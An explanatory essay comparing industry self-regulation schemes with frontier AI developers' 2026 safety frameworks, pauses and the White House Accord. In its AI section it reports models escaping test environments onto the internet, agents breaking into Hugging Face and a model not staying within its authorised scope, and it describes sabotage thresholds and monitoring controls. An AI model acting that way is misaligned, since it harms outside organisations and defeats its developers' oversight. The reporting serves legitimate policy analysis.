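If a breach earns £10,000 and detection would cost the firm £40,000, the firm complies when the chance of detection is at least one in four. In the approach economists take from Gary Becker's 1968 work, the enforcer can set the chance of detection and the fine separately, so higher fines generally deter more. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* presents a model in which higher fines do not generally deter more, because harsher punishment also narrows the range of monitoring the enforcer can put into practice.

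F is everything a firm loses if it is caught, including fines, compensation and lost customers. Delay reduces the present value of F. At an interest rate of 10%, £1 million payable in ten years is equivalent to about £386,000 today. A salesperson mis-selling a British pension in 1989 had little reason to think about the eventual compensation, and might well have left the firm before it had to pay.

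In most of the historical cases, the low probability of detection, p, was a bigger problem than the size of the penalty, F. Nobody at the NASD looked for the odd-eighths convention, so p was close to zero. When p is 1%, F has to be a hundred times the gain to deter a violation.

The inequality describes only firms that weigh up a breach. A company that has trained its staff badly may not know that it is breaking a rule, and a bigger fine won't change much until someone points out the problem. This is partly why INPO's evaluations could be useful even without fines.

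### The detection rate an industry body would choose

An industry body acting for its members would choose some policing, but less than its customers want. An invented example shows why.

An adviser invests customers' money and can pocket £1,000 by falsely reporting that an investment did badly. If he is caught, he loses £2,000. A detection rate of 50% is therefore enough to keep him honest. At a lower rate, customers can still keep him honest by promising a bonus for reporting a good result, as long as the bonus covers the difference between £1,000 and the expected penalty. At 30%, the expected penalty is £600, so the bonus must be £400.

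There are 100 possible customers, and each £10 of the bonus deters one of them. Those who sign up also pay a basic fee of £200. For simplicity, we assume that every customer ends up paying the bonus and that the industry body's investigations cost nothing.

| Detection rate | Bonus needed | Customers | Advisers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £1,000 | 0 | £0 |
| 30% | £400 | 60 | £36,000 |
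| 45% | £100 | 90 | £27,000 |
| 50% | £0 | 100 | £20,000 |

Left alone, the industry body would choose 30%. A lower rate would frighten off too many customers, and a higher one would cut the bonuses by more than the extra customers are worth.

Now suppose a public regulator would choose 45%, and will take over if the industry body's rate is lower. The regulator knows the business less well, and its investigations add £100 to each customer's bill. Ten more customers stay away, which leaves the advisers with £24,000. The industry body does better by choosing 45% itself, which leaves them with £27,000. It has no reason to choose a higher rate, since 46% would reduce the advisers' income to £25,760. The threat of a takeover cuts the bonus from £400 to £100 without the regulator investigating anyone.

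### The formal model

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) worked this argument out in full in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*. The players in their model are customers, the agents who serve them, a self-regulatory organization (SRO) and a government. Van Koten and Ortmann (2014) set out the order in which they move in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*.

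1. The SRO announces how likely it is to investigate an agent who reports a poor result. It wants its members, the agents, to do as well as possible.
2. The government sees this rate and decides whether to add investigations of its own. It wants customers to do as well as possible, but its investigations cost more because it has less information.
3. Customers work out the smallest success fee that will keep an agent honest. Those with a better use for their money stay out, and the rest pay the expected cost of investigations in advance.
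4. Agents report their results. The SRO or the government investigates some of the poor ones, and an agent who has lied pays the largest penalty available.

Without government oversight, the self-regulatory organization (SRO) investigates less often than customers would choose. Its control of enforcement gives agents market power even if they otherwise compete. If all customers had equally good alternatives, the SRO would set the investigation rate so low that agents would collect everything above the value of the alternative through the success fee.

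When the model includes a government, the SRO raises its investigation rate to the one the government would choose if it were the only investigator. The government then has no reason to investigate. Both sides prefer this outcome to public investigation, because customers pay less for the investigations and more customers take part.

Van Koten and Ortmann calculated payoffs for eight versions of the game and tested the theory in a laboratory. To make the game playable, they limited each side to three investigation rates. In their main version the rates were 0%, 32% and 67%, and a government investigation cost four times as much as one by the SRO.

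| SRO's rate | SRO's payoff with no government | Government's best reply | SRO's payoff after the reply | Customers' payoff after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | 17 | 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | 11 | 0% | 11 | 13 |

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) that faces no government response picks 32%, which gives it 17 and customers 7. If it expects the government to respond, it picks 67%, which gives it 11 and customers 13.

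In two of the eight versions, however, the SRO does best by investigating at the lower rate and letting the government investigate at the same rate. This is partly because the choice of rates is limited, so the SRO cannot pick the exact one that would satisfy the government. Real supervisors and SROs also have limited options, so an outcome in which both investigate may be more realistic than it looks.

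The participants behaved as the theory predicted. However, they played only the SRO and the government, and the experimenters assumed that customers and agents would respond as predicted. The participants could also see both sides' payoffs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people follow the model's logic when a table shows them the payoffs, but weaker evidence about an SRO whose supervisor has to guess what it is doing.

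The historical cases broke several of the model's assumptions. The model assumes that the government knows the SRO's true rate, but the SIB relied on British SROs' self-assessments. It also assumes that the government has its powers ready, but the FSA had no specific rules for LIBOR. Finally, it assumes that the government wants more enforcement than the SRO does, which might not be true of an underfunded or captured agency.

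The model's least realistic assumption is probably that customers know how weak the policing is and adjust what they pay. People who bought personal pensions in 1988 did not know this. If the customers in the invented example wrongly trusted their advisers, all 100 would sign up without offering a bonus. With no policing, the advisers could take £1,000 from each on top of the £200 fee, or £120,000 in all, more than three times the most they could earn from informed customers. The model therefore understates how tempting lax enforcement is when customers can't judge the product.

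Policing by an SRO can also displace other kinds of discipline. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), customers can punish a suspect agent by harming his reputation as well as by paying for investigations. An SRO's investigations can crowd out the reputational penalties, which makes agents better off and customers worse off.

### Which firms join, and which keep their promises

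In the model, every agent belongs to the SRO. When firms can choose whether to join, a scheme may attract the wrong ones, a problem known as adverse selection. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from membership in a respected scheme, and if nobody checks its conduct, it can belong with almost no effort. Responsible Care seems to have had this problem, since King and Lenox found that its members polluted more than comparable companies.

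*Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared the environmental programmes of four American trade associations. Dirtier firms tended to join where the association had no explicit penalty for ignoring its code, while a credible threat of expulsion helped a programme avoid this. The finding fits the theory well, but with only four programmes it is hard to separate the effect of the penalty from other differences between industries such as forestry and chemicals.

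Associations can't simply add harsh penalties, because the antitrust limits that constrained Responsible Care also apply to them. In *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, a speech he gave as FTC chairman, Pitofsky said that courts would not accept "self-regulation" designed to exclude innovative rivals. He also warned against letting rigid or outdated readings of the law block well-intended schemes. The NASD's treatment of the small firms that traded quickly against its market makers suggests that his concern about exclusion was reasonable. A statute can give an industry body clearer authority to punish members, but then a public agency has to check that the body isn't punishing them for competing.

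Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined what firms do after promising to police themselves. They followed American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Sites were more likely to keep their promises when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and less likely to if they had a history of breaking the law. Sites were also more likely to follow through when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment.

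The last result seems to conflict with the model, in which a threat makes the SRO stricter. One explanation is that a company facing a particular penalty will promise almost anything to satisfy the inspector, whereas a company that expects regular inspections has to behave well for years. Willing companies may also have been better run to begin with, and the study could not assign threats at random. But the finding on inspections weakens the case for saving money by withdrawing government inspectors once an industry has promised to regulate itself.

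### Enforced self-regulation

In 1982, John Braithwaite proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules and the state enforces them. This is one alternative if industry bodies are too close to their members and governments know too little about each business. Ayres and Braithwaite included a revised version in *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

Under the proposal, a company drafts rules suited to its operations and sends them to a public agency, which approves them or returns them as too weak. The company then employs compliance staff to inspect its operations and report violations. If managers overrule the compliance staff, the head of compliance must tell the agency, and failing to do so is an offence. The agency audits the compliance staff's work and can prosecute serious breaches of the company's rules as breaches of the law.

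Suppose a chemical company proposes to test its pressure valves every three months. The agency insists on monthly tests, then approves the rule. A year later, a compliance officer finds that one plant has missed two tests, and the plant manager refuses to stop production. The officer reports this, and the agency can prosecute the company without having written a rule on valves for every plant in the country.

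The main attraction of self-regulation is a higher probability of detecting violations. Compliance staff are in the building all year, the company pays for them, and they know where to look. The law provides the penalty. A company can also change its rules as its technology changes, if the agency approves changes quickly.

Approving thousands of rulebooks would be an enormous job, and each company has a reason to propose easy rules. Small firms can't afford a compliance department. Independence is the weakest of the six conditions, because the compliance officer depends on the company for a salary and a career. A legal duty to report gives the officer some protection against pressure from above, but the company can still deny the officer a promotion.

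Vague rules also make self-regulation hard to oversee. Bamberger (2006), in *Regulation as Delegation*, argues that monitoring and threats of punishment are badly suited to overseeing judgement. An agency can prove that a company missed a monthly test much more easily than it can prove that a company failed to "manage risk appropriately", because even a careful company can make a judgement that turns out badly.

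Ayres and Braithwaite wanted agencies to start with persuasion and escalate through warnings and fines to the loss of a licence. They also wanted public-interest groups to have access to the same information as the agency, so that officials could not quietly make lenient deals. The groups would need enough expertise to use that information, which is difficult in technical industries.

### The cases compared

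Enforced self-regulation bypasses the industry body, whereas most of the historical schemes relied on one. The table shows how those schemes rate against the six conditions. Some ratings are debatable, especially those for shared stake, which nobody measured directly.

| Scheme | Coverage | Independence | Access | Sanctions | Public backstop | Shared stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASD, 1983 to 1996 | Full | No, dealers dominated | Yes, but poorly used | Weak | The SEC, which acted late | Strong, but against customers |
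| New York Stock Exchange to 2003 | Everyone on its floor | No, member firms' heads on the board | Yes, but poorly used | Little used | The SEC, which acted late | Weak |
| FINRA | Nearly full for brokerage | Mixed | Yes | Mixed, many sanctioned brokers stay | The SEC | Weak |
| British SROs, 1986 to 2001 | Nearly full | Weak | Yes, but poorly used | Small fines, late compensation | The SIB, which lacked good information | Weak |
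| LIBOR to 2012 | Panel banks could leave | No | No | Almost none | No specific powers | Weak |
| Auditors' peer review, 1977 to 2002 | Nearly full | No | Disputed audits excluded | Weak | The SEC, which did little | Weak |
| INPO | Full | Partial | Regular, but no power over documents | Embarrassment and insurance costs | The NRC | Strong |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | About a tenth of companies | No | Mostly self-assessment | Almost none | None for the codes | Moderate |

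Self-regulation comes closest to needing a public backstop when the possible victims are outsiders. LIBOR lacked one and failed badly, while INPO's evaluations carried more weight because the NRC could close a plant. The early London Stock Exchange managed without legal backing, but its rules mainly protected brokers from each other, and brokers who were cheated could recognise it and complain. A backstop is clearly not sufficient, since the SEC was the NASD's backstop throughout the odd-eighths affair.

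Access to a firm's files also looks necessary. Reviewers who couldn't open the Enron files could not find what was wrong with them. But the NASD, the New York Stock Exchange and IMRO all had access and missed serious misconduct, so those with access must also have a reason to look. Legal power to demand documents is less essential. INPO eventually saw Philadelphia Electric's files without it, but only after the NRC had shut the plant.

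An industry body can cover an industry without compulsory membership if membership is valuable enough to firms. The NASD used trade discounts to attract dealers, and the nuclear operators' insurer required them to belong to INPO. A public agency's penalties can also make up for an industry body's weak ones if the agency learns about problems in time.

Independence matters less when a self-regulator's members share a stake in preventing harm because they would suffer from it too. Nuclear operators controlled INPO's board and money, but their influence was less dangerous because a serious accident would have hurt them as well as the public. Nasdaq dealers also policed one another keenly, but they profited from quoting wide spreads, and their customers paid for it. Independence matters most in cases like this and the selling of pensions, where members profit from the harm.

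Practitioners have also listed conditions. CFA Institute's *Self-Regulation in the Securities Markets* (2013) puts surveillance and enforcement first, together with authority to make binding rules. Carson adds a market large enough to bear the cost of a second regulator, a clear division of work between the two regulators, and an industry willing to pay. He thinks self-regulation is more likely to succeed when more of his nine conditions hold, but notes that it has worked in many markets that lacked some of them. Both lists are based on experienced people's judgement rather than tested results, and CFA Institute represents investment professionals, but the conditions overlap a good deal with what the cases suggest.

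The evidence on outside inspection conflicts. PCAOB inspections appear to have improved audits, while certification under Responsible Care had no detectable effect. The PCAOB's inspectors examined individual files and could punish what they found, which probably explains much of the difference. Yet King and two colleagues found, according to the Tuck School of Business page, that later members of Responsible Care were more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. This may be compatible with the disappointing results on emissions, because a plant can generate less waste without releasing less of it.

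Ownership is another point of disagreement. The SEC worried that a for-profit exchange would skimp on regulation. In *Demutualization and Enforcement Incentives at Self-regulatory Financial Exchanges*, Reiffen and Robe (2008) argue that an exchange run for shareholders may enforce customer protection more aggressively than one run for its members, because shareholders don't collect what dealers take from customers. Specialists at the New York Stock Exchange did much of their damage while members still owned it, which fits this argument but hardly proves it.

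The cases also conflict on publicity. It made peer review useful to audit clients, but INPO avoids it so that plant staff will speak freely. A possible compromise is to publish overall ratings and keep interviews confidential, although it is hard to know how much less candid staff would be.

Even a regulator that meets the conditions can fail. Lenders mis-sold payment protection insurance under the Financial Services Authority (FSA), probably because the low chance of detection kept the expected penalty (p × F) well below the gain from mis-selling (g).

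### Scandals and quiet successes

Historians, journalists and legislatures write far more about schemes that fail than about those that work. *Double Deference in Administrative Law* mentions American self-regulatory arrangements for farm marketing, clinical laboratories, the review of Medicare services and the reliability of the electricity grid. Few people outside those fields have heard of them. CFA Institute gives the Global Investment Performance Standards, a set of rules for how investment managers report their returns, as an example of successful voluntary self-regulation. It administers the standards, so it is not a neutral judge of their success.

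Studying mainly failures can make a harmless feature look dangerous. Suppose there are 100 schemes, firms control 80 of them, and one scheme in ten fails regardless of who controls it. Eight of the ten failures will involve firm control, and someone who studies only those ten will probably blame firm control. Similarly, industry funds nearly all the schemes in the table, including INPO, so industry funding alone can't explain why some failed.

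It is a mistake to count every self-regulatory scheme without scandals as a success, because a weak regulator finds less misconduct and so may have fewer scandals. LIBOR and Nasdaq both looked healthy to most outsiders for years.

Comparing firms inside and outside a scheme, or the same firms before and after a change, is more reliable than relying on histories of scandals. The studies of Responsible Care, foreign auditors and Gujarat's factories all make such comparisons, but they provide little evidence about the value of industry expertise or the best make-up of a board.

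### Why governments take powers back, and why they often stop halfway

Governments usually curtail self-regulation after a scandal with a large, simple loss. Auditors lost their scheme after Enron and WorldCom, the BBA lost control of LIBOR after the Barclays fine, and the NASD had to change after the scandal over Nasdaq's spreads. Politicians had known about some of the weaknesses for years, but a scandal makes it harder for an industry to ask for more time. The timing also depends on politics. Britain's SROs survived the Maxwell scandal under one government, and the next government abolished them within a few years of taking office.

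A near miss may have little effect on a self-regulator's position. The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor's lid was potentially far more dangerous than any overcharging on Nasdaq, but it injured nobody, and INPO kept its role.

Carson describes several pressures on self-regulation that are unrelated to scandal. Rival trading systems can match buyers and sellers without paying for the regulation that an exchange provides, so the exchange wants to shed the cost. Large dealers trade across borders, while an exchange monitors only its own market. Governments have also merged their financial regulators and given them more power to meet international standards. Some industries therefore give up their regulatory work willingly, or with little resistance.

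Complete withdrawal is rarer because the industry body has things the government needs, particularly staff, data and knowledge of individual firms. After the financial crisis, Carson doubted that many governments could hire enough experts to expand their supervision of securities firms, even with bigger budgets. CFA Institute also argues for keeping SROs while agencies such as the SEC are short of money. The argument is somewhat circular, because an agency that relies on an SRO for decades has little chance to build its own expertise.

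The changeover is risky too. Carson warns that open cases can be neglected as they pass between regulators, experienced staff can leave and supervision can weaken. Britain reduced these risks by leaving the SROs' boards legally in charge during the changeover. LIBOR was even harder to interrupt, so Wheatley kept it going under a new administrator.

Reformers also tend to remove only the function that failed. The NASD changed its board and structure after 1996 but continued to examine and discipline dealers. Leaving the other functions with the industry can be sensible when a public agency could not easily take them over, but it leaves the industry well placed to try to regain its influence once public anger fades, as FINRA did in November when it proposed ending the public majority on its board.

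## AI developers' own safety frameworks

Frontier developers have no SRO. Each leading company has written its own safety framework, tests its own models against it and decides what to do about the results. In a securities firm, the compliance department would do this work, and an SRO and a government regulator would oversee it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a similar Frontier Safety Framework, with thresholds it calls Critical Capability Levels.

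### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

A framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model dangerous without extra safeguards. The company tests each new model to see how close it comes to the threshold. If the model has reached it, or might have, the company adds those safeguards before going further.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A model crosses the simplest if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain several protections. Filters screen what users ask and what the model answers, with exemptions for vetted users. Outsiders can earn rewards for finding ways round the filters. Security controls protect the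 model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model without filters.

Another threshold covers a model that could substitute for the few hundred or so specialists who can now design new weapons of this kind. A further threshold covers a model that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, for example by manipulating how a company trains its next model or the evidence used to judge whether that model is safe.

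The fourth threshold, automated research, is the hardest to define. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible main reason. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold improvement. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so progress has doubled in speed when developers achieve that in one year.

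Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July version covers the case where AI tools speed research up while something else slows it down. Suppose a shortage of chips cuts the normal ninefold improvement to threefold, and AI tools bring it back to ninefold. The tools are then contributing as much as everything else combined, but progress is no faster than before, so this part of the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should apply to runaway acceleration. That is defensible, though it requires the company to estimate how fast its research would have gone without its own product.

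Even the clearer thresholds leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Bamberger described this problem with vague rules. An outsider who could easily show that Anthropic had skipped a test would find it hard to show that it had misread one.

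### Who decides

Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models and safeguards. Its experts write the report, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision. They then report the decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing Anthropic's directors. They need explicit approval from both only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other companies already create.

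Anthropic has to obtain an outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out information a reader would need to judge it. Anthropic itself interprets this threshold, the hardest of its thresholds, and its interpretation determines whether an outsider must see the full report. But the trust can ask for a review at any time, and since April 2026 it has also had to approve the reviewer.

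Anthropic's reviewers have better terms than the auditors' peer reviewers did. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income. It sees nearly everything in the report and can publish its criticisms, apart from confidential details. Anthropic admits there are no well-established organisations for this work and calls the arrangement an experiment.

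OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each, OpenAI assesses whether a model has reached a level called High or a more dangerous one, Critical. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's executives, who decide. A board committee oversees the executives.

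### One decision: GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the Critical level, having rated its earlier models no higher than High. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

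1. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests on a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended automatic monitoring to every use of the model that could take actions on a computer.
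2. On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. This is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned training run of this kind, which it restarted on 28 August.
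3. On 1 September, with more test results, it designated Astra as Critical, the first model to receive that rating, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).
4. Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers, as AFP reported.

OpenAI deserves credit for taking the first step on a suspicion. If it had waited until it was sure, it would have kept developing Astra under weaker controls for another 25 days. The NASD, by comparison, did not investigate the odd-eighths convention even after its own committee had discussed it.

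The precautions were also more demanding than a company would need if it only wanted good publicity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran the tests, chose the safeguards and decided that they were good enough. It said government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model, but the framework gave none of them the power to make OpenAI wait longer. OpenAI also attributed the delay to an incident in July, when a large number of its agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI gave both reasons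 for the delay, so nobody can tell how long it would have paused because of the framework alone.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that the promise meant that Anthropic would stop developing and releasing its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger.

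On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this pledge with two lists. The first contains its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. The second contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If the careful developers stopped and the others continued, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid, because nobody knew in advance which safeguards would work.

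Douglas had the same worry about over-the-counter dealers in 1938, and his answer was to bring them under the rules. Anthropic also wants its rivals covered and recommends that outside bodies judge all frontier developers' safety arguments, but in the meantime it has loosened its own rule. The argument for loosening it is strongest if Anthropic really is more careful than its rivals, which the company is not well placed to judge.

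The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts an exchange in October 2026 between Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin's complaints included the loss of the commitment to slow down or stop, and the creation of a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei replied by pointing to Anthropic's actions, including its support for a Californian safety law, its aggressive filtering of biological questions and its decision to delay a model called Mythos. Thezvi, who is often critical of the company, accepted that these had required considerable sacrifice. They are evidence about Anthropic's intentions, but Calvin was objecting that the public now has to rely on those intentions.

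### Clauses that depend on rivals

An appendix about competitors keeps part of the old pledge. If Anthropic has a model past the automated research threshold, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This clause may seldom apply, because clear evidence of a safe lead would be hard to find. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

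If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. If one competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything. These clauses can raise standards, but they depend on Anthropic knowing what its rivals do privately, and the company concedes that it will often lack this information.

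In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first check that the danger had really changed, then announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival.

The last condition prevents a complete race to the bottom, but it lets the least careful company influence everyone else. Suppose three developers test their models for 12, 10 and 2 weeks before release. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the first two could cut their testing to three weeks and still be more protective than the third. If they had made unconditional promises, they would have lost customers to the third company but would not have changed their tests.

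### Frequent revisions

Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety policy in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. A few tightened the policy, such as the one that let the trust demand an outside review. In May 2025 the company narrowed it so that the security standard then in force no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. It argued that too few employees could manage such a theft to affect the risk much.

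In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) does have a section on harmful manipulation, but this is a separate document, published in May of that year to show how the company's practices match new legal requirements. OpenAI still bases its handling of the most serious risks on its Preparedness Framework.

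Revisions can also be quick. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can propose an amendment, which the board can approve after consulting the trust and publish on the day it takes effect. By comparison, FINRA spent eight months on its rule about brokers' side jobs and took public comment. Anthropic publishes a record of each change, so outsiders can see what it has given up, but they have no chance to object beforehand.

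### Whether companies keep their promises

In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their models for security, share information about risks and develop ways to identify AI-generated content. A year later, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, MIT Technology Review found progress on adversarial testing, cybersecurity and marking AI-generated content, but less on publicly reporting what models could do and giving outsiders ways to report problems.

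FedScoop points out that companies might have done some of this without the pledge, a problem that also affected studies of Responsible Care. A company that already planned to test its models loses nothing by promising to, so keeping the promise may show only that it was easy to keep. The harder tasks are a better test, and the companies had made less progress on some of them.

Shortly after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop also asked 16 signatories whether they would stand by their promises to his predecessor. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Silence suggests that some firms saw the commitments partly as an arrangement with one administration, though it does not prove that any company had abandoned them.

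Much of the evidence about these frameworks comes from the companies themselves. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it admitted four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which could make the model look less capable than it was. It had also changed some tests without updating the policy, and had not designed its tests in one area to show how large a safety margin remained. It judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the numerical safety margin.

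Anthropic's shortfalls sound minor, and few companies volunteer such things. The new testing interval may also have been sensible, since the company found that the old one led to rushed tests. Still, Anthropic found its own breaches, decided how serious they were and relaxed two of the rules it had broken, none of which a broker caught by FINRA can do.

Anthropic also grades its own progress towards its published safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says it completed one of them in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways past Anthropic's weapons filters as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic compared the system's findings with those of reward programmes it had run between April and September. The goal is measurable and the comparison is fair, but Anthropic designed the system,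 made the comparison and announced the result.

Outside checks are beginning. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed an Anthropic risk report. According to thezvi's summary, METR doubted the method but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic has also promised to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewers will examine whether it followed its procedures, not whether its models were safe. The peer review of Arthur Andersen had a similar focus on procedures.

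No government inspector visits AI developers to check whether they have followed their own safety frameworks. Short and Toffel found that heavy inspection made industrial sites more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In 2026, several developers' models accessed computer systems without permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

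These incidents happened while companies were testing models, so safeguards that began at release would have come too late. OpenAI admitted that before the summer it had not monitored every training run and test in which a model could use tools, because it had concentrated on those it thought most dangerous.

The companies also restrained themselves in ways that few securities firms did. After further incidents involving its agents, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, according to the Associated Press. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

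On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay of its own. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Eadicicco (2026) instead describes the announcement in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

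Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. This is reasonable, since a six-week delay would halve a three-month lead.

Anthropic made this decision nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause. A company evidently doesn't need a binding rule to stop, and critics of the February change should take that into account. But customers, employees and governments cannot plan around a pause that starts and ends on the chief executive's judgement at the time. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that voluntary pauses are enough. On the same day, both companies' leaders pointed to their own pauses while calling for tighter rules on advanced AI, according to Grande (2026).

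AI developers' calls for rules may be partly self-interested, because a company that has already slowed down benefits if its rivals have to do the same. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. The warning is reasonable, but a rule that helps the company that asked for it can also help the public.

### The White House Accord

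On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. It describes four layers of control for any company that develops and deploys frontier models:

- controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including checks that they do not hack into other systems
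- an internal team that tests whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that tests them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

This is close to the arrangement public companies have for auditing their accounts, including the committee of directors, but it lacks the parts that Congress added after Enron. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that there are no penalties and no federal agency to supervise the companies. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. Each company can therefore agree with its auditor on what to examine. It can also choose and presumably pay the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there.

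Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and left open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met the companies to agree on one. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates the White House announced.

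| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

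The deadlines make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But meeting them is little evidence that the work is good. Four weeks is also a short time to hire an auditor when, according to Anthropic, there are no well-established organisations for reviewing risk reports. A company in a hurry is likely to pick an auditor it already knows.

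The government has some leverage outside the accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. The firm expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. A federal task force is also considering how to use existing liability laws against AI companies. If a company publishes a safety framework and ignores it, the FTC might be able to treat the framework as a deceptive statement. That would penalize the company for breaking its promise, but it would also give companies a reason to promise less.

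### The Paris declaration

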